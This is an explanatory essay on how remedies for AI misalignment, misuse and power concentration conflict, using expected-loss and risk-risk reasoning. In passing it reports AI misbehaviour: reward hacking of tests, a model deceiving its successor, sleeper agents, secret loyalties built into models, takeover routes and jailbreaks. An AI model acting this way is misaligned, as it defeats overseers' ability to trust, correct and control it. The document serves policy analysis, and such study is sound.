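# Weighing AI misalignment, misuse and power concentration when their remedies conflict

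## Three risks and the remedies that conflict

Misalignment, misuse and power concentration are three of the main ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do very large and perhaps permanent harm. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed measures against each, but some of those measures work against one another. For example, a government that limits the most capable AI models to a few vetted users keeps the models away from would-be attackers, but also gives those users an advantage over everyone else. How to choose in such cases is partly a question of AI policy and partly one of decision theory, the study of how to act when outcomes are uncertain.

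### The three risks

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Many examples are small, such as a coding assistant that finds a way to pass the tests without fixing the program. The catastrophic version is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) retells a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which a company uses each of its models to help build and align the next. Agent 4 is badly misaligned and uses deception to make Agent 5 even more so. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks this has become less likely but does not rule it out. The usual reason for expecting such a system to want control is that power and resources help with almost any goal, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain in *Misalignment or misuse?*. Humans could also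 lose control without any seizure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of influence as AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and the state.

Misuse means using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A small group without a virologist might use a model's guidance to make a pandemic virus. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that capable models could soon help people do this quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise.

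Power concentration is when a small group uses AI to gain lasting, unchecked control over a state or the world. Barak imagines a tax authority staffed by AI. Today, a president who wants to ruin political opponents must rely on officials who may leak, report the abuse or resign. AI systems in the same posts might do none of these things, and the president would no longer need the officials' consent.

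The extreme case of power concentration is human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control, either through a coup or by wearing down the institutions that would stop them. AI takeover requires systems that act against their operators' wishes, but a would-be dictator needs systems that carry out orders. Preventing disobedience therefore does nothing to stop the dictator and may help. People also disagree about which takeover would be worse. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively argues that future AI systems will on average live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that several forum members had considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably less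 bad.

### Control and distribution

Barak places many proposed remedies on an axis from control to distribution. At the control end, only governments or trusted parties may use frontier models (the most capable at a given time), and rules limit open release and the circulation of AI research. At the distribution end, many people and organisations have strong models, and outsiders can see what governments and AI companies do with theirs. Fear of misuse tends to push policy towards control, and fear of concentrated power tends to push it towards distribution.

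Barak expects neither extreme to turn out well but leans towards distribution. He accepts narrow restrictions that address a specific, measurable risk, and distrusts broad ones based on hypothetical dangers. Part of his argument is that a model closed to the public would still be used for national security work and research on its own successors. He regards these as the riskiest uses, and failures in closed settings can go unnoticed. He reasons that a model reliable enough for those jobs should be safe enough to offer widely with good monitoring.

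That inference is stronger for some dangers than for others. A vetted research team probably includes nobody who wants to start a pandemic, whereas a billion users may well include someone who does, and one success could be enough. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, so he wants defenders to have it quickly. He is less sure of this for biological weapons, and treats a model's refusal to answer as a way to gain time for faster vaccines, early outbreak detection and screening of DNA orders.

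In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everybody, as Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The department lifted the controls within days of that, after Anthropic had agreed to measures that included looking for security risks and addressing them, DW reported. The government was worried about misuse, but while the controls were in force, one official was deciding which organisations could use the company's most powerful model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic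 Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the department's use of export-control law as unprecedented.

### Restricting open weights

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. A developer who releases them as open weights lets anyone download, modify and run the model. A company that keeps the weights and serves the model from its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious ones and cut off users. After an open release, the developer can do none of this, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Amodei adds that the developer cannot take the weights back. Restricting open release therefore lowers the risk of misuse.

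Restricting the release of model weights raises the risk of power concentration, because it leaves a few companies as the only source of strong models. By August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that reliance on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure, weakens competition and hides faults from outsiders. Restrictions could either raise or lower the risk of misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that open release makes it harder to ensure that whoever runs a model keeps it aligned, but also lets independent researchers with little money study safety.

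Much of this dispute is about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories say that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers, and his main example is biology. Both could be right about their own examples, in which case restricting biological capabilities would make more sense than restricting open weights in general.

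The benefit of a restriction also depends on how far it reaches. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If the US stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models, attackers could still download Chinese ones. If it then banned US businesses from using Chinese models, it would reduce the options of law-abiding firms but hardly affect anyone planning an attack. Amodei opposes such a ban for that reason, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

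### Merging frontier development into one project

Some plans would combine the leading Western developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the likely effects. The main hope is to reduce the risk of misalignment, since developers in a race have reason to neglect safety, and a project without domestic rivals could more easily slow down at the dangerous stage. Misuse might also fall, because model weights could be harder to steal from a single project with government security.

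The project would increase power concentration in several ways. No rival company would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. People outside the project would lose the cheaper and better AI services that competition brings. The project would also grow closer to the US government, nearly merging two centres of power. And someone could more easily build a secret loyalty into its AI, a hidden disposition to serve one person or faction, because fewer independent experts could catch it.

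The gains from centralisation are less certain than this drawback. China might respond by centralising and speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights, in which case the race would continue between states. A merger could even increase the risk of AI takeover. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", chiefly because of power concentration, but it stresses how unsure it is. Its researchers put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many others do, and they admit that AI takeover, which they had not modelled, could be likely and harmful enough to outweigh everything else.

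They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project that must share its models with competing companies is very different from an unchecked monopoly. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* rates a proposal for several countries to build AGI jointly as the most desirable feasible option, again with low confidence and with power concentration among the main doubts.

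### Making AI reliably obedient

The most direct answer to misalignment is to make AI do what its operators want. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a sufficiently capable AGI that ignores its operators may take over, but one that follows them will also help them dominate everyone else if that is what they want. Their term "misuse" covers both mass-casualty attacks and a seizure of power by the operators, so on their account obedience can lower the risk of misalignment while raising the risks of misuse and power concentration.

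They look at the techniques that researchers actually use:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses those predictions to adjust the first model.
- Representation engineering inserts patterns into a model's internal activity that make it more honest, say, or less inclined to seek power.
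- Work on corrigibility aims at systems that people can correct from outside.

Without some such training, a system is too unpredictable for anyone to use in carrying out a long plan, and training removes that obstacle for malicious plans too. The techniques that make a model more honest can also make it more deceptive, and a system that accepts correction can accept it from a dictator. Developers try to counter this by training models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and a little further training can overwrite the refusal training. A model's exposure to misuse depends on who has access to it. Anyone who can type a prompt can try to trick it, but changing its internal activity requires the weights, which are held by designers whom a government may be able to coerce.

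Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still think the conflict can be avoided in principle. Much depends on whose goals the system serves. If it served everyone whose interests count morally, no one would be left out for its operators to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, and some degree of it might prevent a takeover without making the system a dependable tool for tyranny, though they note that a partly aligned system might instead carry both risks. A system might match its operators' present goals without following every later change in them. That would make it less useful for a long plot, but it could become misaligned as those goals changed. Among existing lines of research, they favour robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under hostile or unfamiliar inputs, and AI control, which tries to prevent damage even from a system that is working against its overseers.

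The two philosophers describe mechanisms but don't measure the size of their effects, and they call the matter speculative. It is also unclear how much of the added danger is due to safety work, because companies want helpful models for commercial reasons and would train for helpfulness even if nobody feared a takeover.

Barak wants models of good character, but he expects a defence to fail if it relies on that character to make an otherwise obedient model refuse orders that would help someone grab power. He argues that a model inside a classified network would have too little information to recognise a coup, and that military users will press for models that refuse less. He also does not want to give AI the autonomy it would need to resist such orders. He would rather give legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens strong AI of their own so that they can monitor the government.

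The word "alignment" covers several goals that can also conflict. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate three ideals that researchers pursue under that name: systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that do not pursue ends leading to a takeover. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable, but a misaligned model that also comes to understand its own situation better could deceive its testers more effectively. Training a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive may teach it to hide its intent. A model that is more willing to contradict users flatters them less, but may give its developer more influence over what they believe. Jha and colleagues show that these conflicts are possible, but leave it to later experiments to measure how often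 they occur. Even so, an official who demands "more alignment" has not specified which risk to reduce.

### Measures that help with more than one risk

Many measures lower one risk without raising another, and some lower several. For example, an auditor who checks a model for hidden loyalties looks for concealed behaviour, and so may find either a loyalty that a developer planted or an aim that nobody intended. Jha and colleagues make a similar point about third-party evaluations but warn that an auditor who tests for demographic bias will learn nothing about a model's ability to copy itself. Forethought adds research into better information security, which is useful however many projects exist, and Barak adds screening of DNA orders and stronger laws against surveillance.

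Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call such measures "uniform improvements" and include among them risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and a slower race between developers. However, slowing the race through a merger would concentrate power. If a measure does help with all three risks, the remaining questions are cost and effort. Other measures require weighing one risk against another.

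### Probability, severity and expected loss

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they always increase misuse, depending on how much each risk changes. Comparing those changes requires the probability and severity of each outcome. Expected loss combines the two by multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity and adding up the results.

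In an invented example, a restriction on open weights lowers the chance of a catastrophic attack from 3 to 2 per cent but raises the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 1 to 1.5 per cent. If the attack counts as 10 units of harm and the dictatorship as 30, the restriction removes 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 units of expected loss and adds 0.005 × 30 = 0.15, so it does more harm than good. If the dictatorship counts as 15 units instead, the restriction adds only 0.075 and is worth having. Changing only the judgement of how bad a dictatorship would be reverses the conclusion.

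Real cases are harder because nobody can look these numbers up and because one catastrophe may cause or prevent another. A usable method has to count a measure's effects on every risk, including risks its supporters did not consider, and compare the versions of a policy that governments could actually carry out. It needs a common scale for deaths, lost freedom and lost human control, or a way to choose without one. It must also help people who disagree about the probabilities, at least by showing which of their disagreements would change the decision.

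## Total risk and the effect of one more step

Supporting whatever lowers the largest risk can be a mistake, either because the remedy creates other risks or because the same effort would have done more good against a smaller risk.

### Counting the risks that a remedy creates

Regulators faced the first problem long before AI. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects cases in which American health and environmental policies reduced one danger and created another. Its method, risk-risk analysis, separates the target risk, which a regulator wants to lower, from the countervailing risks that the remedy raises.

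*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites US government figures, according to which driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved more people than they killed, but driver-side airbags saved about 79 lives for each death they caused, and passenger-side airbags only about 5. A single total for all airbags would have hidden this difference and the fact that the passengers killed were children.

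Wiener's rule is to maximise the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in countervailing risks. He rejects both "do no harm", which would rule out most medicine, and ignoring side effects. Since analysis takes time and money, he would study a side effect only as far as the likely improvement in the decision justifies. He also looks for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both kinds of risk. For example, a weaker airbag spares some children but fails to save some adults, while putting children in the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust their force can protect both groups. Auditing AI models for hidden loyalties is also risk-superior.

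The size of a side effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. Workers who strip asbestos from buildings face dangers, but Wiener notes that only the danger beyond what they would have faced in another job counts as a side effect of the cleanup. Likewise, someone who objects that a limit on open weights empowers a few AI companies should count only the power those companies would not have had without the limit.

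In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), Wiener writes that regulators neglect side effects partly because agencies have narrow missions and separate territories, and partly because the people harmed often have no voice in the decision. An agency set up to stop AI-assisted bioterrorism could overlook a gradual concentration of power for the same reasons. Wiener usually recommends correcting policies as experience accumulates, but he makes an exception for risks that could end civilisation, because nobody can wait for one to happen and learn from it. Precautions against these risks can also make another catastrophe more likely. For example, *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, from the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that using nuclear explosives against asteroids makes sense only if it lowers the risk from asteroids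 by more than it raises the risk of another catastrophe.

Some critics distrust the practice of weighing one risk against another. On solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) notes that advocates of more research talk of "risk-risk" trade-offs much more than opponents do. This framing dismisses the idea that geoengineering might be too dangerous to consider at all, and implies that opponents have misjudged one of the risks. An AI company can similarly present its own dominance as something society must accept to avoid a takeover by machines. Comparing risks can still rule out a measure that creates a large enough risk of its own, but comparing only two options favours whoever chose them.

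### Adding up three risks

Suppose that misalignment, misuse and power concentration could each cause a catastrophe, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the chances of escaping each one. The total risk is therefore:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

The philosopher Toby Ord treats combined risks this way in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future. Independence is a strong assumption because one catastrophe may cause or prevent another.

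With invented probabilities of 30, 10 and 10 per cent, the chance of escaping everything is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567, and the total risk is 43.3 per cent. Four changes would lower it by very different amounts:

| Change | Total risk afterwards | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30% risk | 19.0% | 24.3 |
| Remove one 10% risk | 37.0% | 6.3 |
| Cut the 30% risk by a hundredth, to 29.7% | 43.06% | 0.24 |
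| Cut one 10% risk by a tenth, to 9% | 42.67% | 0.63 |

Nobody has a way to remove the largest risk, though doing so would help almost four times as much as removing either of the others. Real decisions are closer to the choice between the last two rows. If the same budget could pay for either option, it should be spent on reducing the smaller risk.

The formula also shows how much a remedy for one risk can increase another before total risk rises. Suppose the 30 per cent risk is misalignment, and merging the leading AI developers would lower it to 27 per cent but make a dictatorship more likely. Total risk stays the same when 0.73 × 0.9 × (1 − q) = 0.567, where q is the new probability of dictatorship. This gives q ≈ 13.7 per cent, so the merger lowers total risk if it raises the probability of dictatorship by less than about 3.7 percentage points from the original 10 per cent.

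This calculation treats all catastrophes as equally bad, as does Ord's measure of total risk. *Total existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the assumption is usually sound for existential risks, meaning those that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. It allows exceptions, such as a future that contains suffering on an enormous scale. The assumption is more doubtful for the three AI risks, because people disagree about how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with AI takeover. If a dictatorship were half as bad as the other two catastrophes, and only the worst catastrophe counted when several occurred, the merger could add about 7.8 points before it did net harm.

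### How much the size of a risk matters

A larger risk has some claim to priority even when effort lowers every risk equally fast. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, illustrate this with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent does more good than raising the second to 80 per cent, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 per cent (9 per cent of 40) rather than 3.2 per cent (4 per cent of 80).

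There is a proven general rule for dividing a fixed budget among independent risks when each risk falls in proportion to the money spent on it. For each risk, divide the current chance of surviving it by the amount the whole budget would add to that chance. Money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the two risks share what is left.

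In the example with risks of 30, 10 and 10 per cent, money that takes one point off the 30 per cent risk would have to take about 1.29 points off a 10 per cent risk to do as much good. The 1.29 is the ratio of the two chances of survival, 0.9 ÷ 0.7. The advantage of reducing the larger risk shrinks when the risks are small. In a forum comment on the paper, Elga calculates that with survival chances of 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10 per cent more than an equal improvement in the second.

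People who disagree about the probability of AI takeover should therefore also disagree about how much that probability should affect their priorities. Someone who puts takeover at 90 per cent and misuse at 10 per cent should value a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk nine times as much as the same cut in misuse risk, so almost any progress on misalignment would outweigh large gains elsewhere. Someone who puts every risk below 10 per cent can mostly ignore this effect and focus on wherever effort reduces risk most.

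Most people don't reason this way unaided. In the paper's first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters, knowing the probability of each and how far spending would lower it. They spread the money more evenly than was optimal. They favoured risks that responded well to spending, but gave too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive. Rewording the task to stress survival did not remove the pattern. Participants made this error even with exact probabilities, which no AI policymaker has, so better estimates alone would not fix it.

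### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Funders who compare whole problems often use a framework of scale, neglectedness and tractability. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula the next year. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by an organisation that gives career advice, defines the three factors so that their product is the good done by one more person or dollar:

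- Scale is the good done by solving the problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve.
- Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already receives. The less it receives, the larger the proportional increase that one more dollar brings.

In the earlier example, removing the 30 per cent risk lowers total risk by 24.3 points, and removing a 10 per cent risk lowers it by 6.3. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on the larger problem and $50 million on the smaller, and that doubling the effort on either would solve a tenth of it. An extra $1 million then lowers total risk by about 0.0024 points if spent on the larger problem and about 0.0126 points if spent on the smaller. The money reduces total risk about five times as much when spent on the smaller problem, purely because that problem has received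 less funding.

This result depends on diminishing returns, which arise because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. In that case, if the risks are equally tractable, the best split of spending is proportional to each risk's share of the total. The largest risk in the example would get about two-thirds, so whether the next dollar should go to it depends on whether it already has that much.

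Ord recommends the same division when nobody knows which risk is more tractable. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a forum post by four readers, objects that he takes this principle from an article by Cotton-Barratt that states it without proof, and that he makes little attempt to estimate tractability. They think tractability may differ greatly between risks. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas researchers still disagree about how misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. An extra dollar may therefore achieve less against misalignment. But early research on a poorly understood problem can change what everyone later does about it, and 80,000 Hours counts the information from such research as a benefit of working on new problems.

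The framework also lets anyone make a problem look more urgent by defining it narrowly. Malaria, for example, scores better than global health because it is one of the best parts of global health to work on. Another forum essay, *Against neglectedness*, argues that the 80,000 Hours version gives neglectedness too much weight. This criticism applies best to work that needs a minimum size to succeed. If an inspectorate is useless until it covers every large developer, the first dollars spent on it achieve almost nothing, however neglected the work is.

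The framework also scores one problem at a time, but when remedies conflict, a dollar spent on one problem may make another worse. 80,000 Hours says that scale would ideally include the benefits that spill over to other problems. It should also include the harms that spill over, which could make the product negative for some remedies.

### How much effort each risk receives

Only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, work specifically on extreme power concentration through AI, and fewer do so full time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. These figures put the problem between 8 and 10 on the organisation's neglectedness scale, where every two points stand for a factor of ten and a field with 1,000 full-time staff scores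 6.

Counts of specialists exclude much relevant work. Courts, legislatures, journalists and academics all help to prevent ordinary concentrations of power. Public health agencies and computer security firms reduce misuse without seeing this as work on AI risk, and AI companies train models to follow instructions for commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours generally accounts for such indirect work under tractability rather than neglectedness, reasoning that extra specialists will make slower progress where others have already tried the obvious things. Someone who counts only specialists and doesn't adjust tractability in this way will overestimate how much another specialist can add.

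Although few people work on power concentration, 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Publishing detailed accounts of how a small group might seize power could give someone the idea, and general alarm could prompt people to grab power before others do. Closer government oversight of AI companies would make a coup by a company harder but might make one by officials easier. So an extra person could do harm, depending on the task, even though the field badly needs people. Audits and transparency rules are harder for a would-be dictator to exploit than detailed plans of attack.

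80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could reduce the other risks, for the same reasons that a single AI project might, but the struggle for it could also make everyone more reckless. It does not know which effect is larger, and recommends work on power concentration because the problem is important and neglected in its own right.

### What one more model adds

Developers face a similar question when they decide whether to release a model. A model may be able to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but if textbooks, search engines and existing models explain it equally well, releasing it adds little risk. A model's marginal risk is how much more attackers can do with it than without it.

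Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to the debate about open weights with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that anyone assessing a threat should first establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, then ask what open models add. When they applied this standard to earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk. Their finding was based on the research and models of the time, so it is weak evidence about much stronger models.

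AI companies have since applied similar reasoning to one another. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

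The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different one that loosened this commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which Mowshowitz explains should cover models that pose a serious risk in absolute terms even if they add little to what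 is already available.

The absolute level of risk matters because small increases add up. Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 5% more likely than existing models do, and each developer releases its model because it considers that increase negligible. After fourteen releases, the chance of a successful attack has almost doubled. Each company can truthfully say that it added very little, because each includes its rivals' earlier releases in the baseline.

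A developer can reply that holding back alone would achieve almost nothing, because attackers will use an equally capable model that is already available, and the cautious company will lose customers and influence. This is a good argument about a single decision when the rival model will stay available whatever the company does, for example because its weights are open. It is weaker when the rival could still withdraw its model or add safeguards, and weaker still if a developer goes first partly because it expects others to follow. A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date, or by limiting the total increase in risk across all developers, but no company can enforce such a limit on its competitors.

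Comparing a new model with what attackers already have also leaves out the countervailing risk. If a company withholds a powerful model from the public but keeps using it internally, outside attackers gain no new capabilities, but the company's lead over everyone else grows. A risk-risk analysis of that decision would have to include the growing lead.

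## What changes when one risk causes or prevents another

Multiplying the chances of escaping each catastrophe gives the chance of escaping them all only if the catastrophes are independent. With risks of 30, 10 and 10 per cent, independence gives a 43.3 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. If the two less likely catastrophes happened only in futures that also contained the most likely one, that chance would be 30 per cent. If no two ever happened in the same future, it would be 50 per cent. Dependence also affects the choice of remedy, because a measure against one risk may also lower another, or may prevent something that would have stopped the other from happening.

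Risks may share a cause, such as a race between developers. One risk may also cause another, as when a government uses a terrorist attack to justify emergency powers and never gives them up. One may prevent another, because a dictator who controlled all advanced AI might be able to stop a later AI takeover. And some outcomes fall into more than one category, such as a misaligned AI that rules through a human leader.

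### Shared causes and triggers

A race between AI developers can raise all three risks. Hurried companies may skip tests that would reveal misalignment and release models before their safeguards against misuse work. 80,000 Hours adds that competition or conflict between great powers could lead armies to adopt autonomous weapons too quickly, which would make a coup easier. Weak security is another shared cause. Intruders could steal a developer's model to use in attacks or alter its training so that it serves them, and a misaligned model could alter its successor's training.

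Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance of a reckless race. If it happens, the chance of AI takeover is 50 per cent and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 18 per cent. If it doesn't, the chances are 10 and 2 per cent. Overall, the chance of takeover is then 30 per cent, the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, and the chance of at least one of them is 35.4 per cent. Removing the risk of attack would lower this last figure to 30 per cent, but halving the chance of a race would lower it to 23.6 per cent. Someone who compared only the two catastrophes would miss the better option. This assumes that the race can be slowed without creating a new danger, such as a monopoly.

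Triggers can reverse a decision too. In an earlier invented example, a limit on open weights removed 0.10 units of expected loss by preventing one percentage point of attacks. It added 0.15 units by making a dictatorship half a percentage point more likely, with a dictatorship counted as 30 units of harm. Suppose that this half-point rise reflects only the power the limit gives to a few companies, and that an attack would make a dictatorship 20 percentage points more likely by giving the government an excuse for emergency rule. Preventing one point of attacks then also prevents 0.2 points of dictatorship, which removes another 0.06 units of expected loss. The limit now removes 0.16 units and adds 0.15, so it is just worth having. It breaks even when an attack makes a dictatorship about 17 points more likely. Two people could agree on every figure in the original example and still disagree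 about the limit because they disagree about how democracies would respond to an attack.

Fear of one risk can also prevent another. 80,000 Hours points out that people who suspect their AI is misaligned may be unwilling to use it to grab power, since it might turn on them. Progress on alignment would weaken this deterrent, which is another way that making AI obedient could help a would-be dictator.

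### How a small group could seize power with AI

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on coups enabled by AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They describe three ways such AI would make a coup easier.

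One risk is that AI systems could be loyal to a single leader and would replace people who might refuse to cooperate, as in Barak's example of the tax authority. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about armies, where a head of state might insist that autonomous weapons put the leader's commands above the law. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. After a coup, the new ruler could even replace the people who had supported it.

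AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The chief executive of an AI company might order the company's AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until the armed forces were using systems that secretly served the executive. Careful testing might not reveal the loyalty, especially if the company's technology was far ahead of the testers'. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

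Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons without human engineers who might expose them, or to hack into the military's robots. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Exclusive access would also help with the other routes. A head of state could ask the AI which systems would support a coup, and a chief executive could use it to hide a loyalty so well that no one with weaker AI could find it.

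The report's closing story combines all three. The US government merges frontier development into one project under a director, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, so he has every later system made secretly loyal to him. Other organisations are too far behind to detect the hidden loyalty, and the military buys the resulting systems. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has combat robots surround the White House.

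A 2026 forum essay, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, applies this kind of analysis to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. The essay argues that Mythos makes some coups more plausible, mainly because fewer people would need to cooperate to cause targeted disruption. It sees a useful precedent in Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which strengthens the defences of critical organisations before wider deployment. However, such a programme also gives the chosen organisations abilities that others lack, which is a mild form of exclusive access.

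Davidson and his co-authors argue that most of the routes to a coup they describe would also work for a misaligned AI. An army of robots with a hidden aim can seize a country whether an executive planted the aim or it arose by accident in training. Many defences are therefore the same: audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI can do, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. The danger of coups might also persuade people who think the evidence of misalignment is too weak to justify slowing AI development.

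### Whether a coup would prevent an AI takeover

The report's announcement claimed that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, there would be a strong case for work on preventing coups, because so few people do it. A commenter objected that this ignores pre-emption, since a successful coup would end the race that creates much of the danger of AI takeover. If human takeover loses a tenth of the future's value and AI takeover loses nearly all of it, then making human takeover more likely looks good to anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10 per cent. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes human takeovers would displace AI takeovers and takeover-free futures in proportion to how likely each was.

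To see how much depends on that assumption, set the loss from AI takeover at 1, from human takeover at 0.1 and from no takeover at 0. Let *s* be the share of displaced futures that would otherwise have ended in AI takeover. Each percentage point of added human takeover then brings in 0.1 points of expected loss and takes away *s* points:

change in expected loss = 0.1 − *s*

Suppose AI takeover has a 30 per cent chance when nobody stages a coup, and coups displace other outcomes in proportion to their probability. Then *s* is 0.3, and each percentage point added to the probability of human takeover lowers expected loss by 0.2 points, as the commenter's argument implies.

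Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that AI takeover would be less likely after a coup but argued that successful coups would mostly displace futures with no takeover at all. Plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they could not easily have humans check on it because most humans would oppose the plot. A misaligned AI would therefore have an excellent chance to keep the power for itself. If the AI handed power to the plotters instead, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. If only 5 per cent of the displaced futures would have ended in AI takeover, each added point of human takeover raises expected loss by 0.05 points.

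The two positions meet where *s* is 10 per cent. In general the break-even share equals the loss from human takeover divided by the loss from AI takeover, so it rises as human takeover gets worse:

| Share of displaced futures that would have been AI takeovers | Human takeover a tenth as bad | Half as bad | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
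| 5% | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.95 |

(The figures are changes in expected loss, in points, for each added point of human takeover.)

The argument for tolerating coups thus works only if human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover. If human takeover is worse, as Forethought tentatively believes, a coup would not be worthwhile however much it reduced the chance of AI takeover.

Finnveden gave two reasons to expect less danger of AI takeover after a coup. One is that the coup would end the domestic race, which would reduce the danger. The other is that a successful coup is evidence that AI does what its operators want. Only the first counts in the coup's favour, because the AI would have been just as obedient without the coup.

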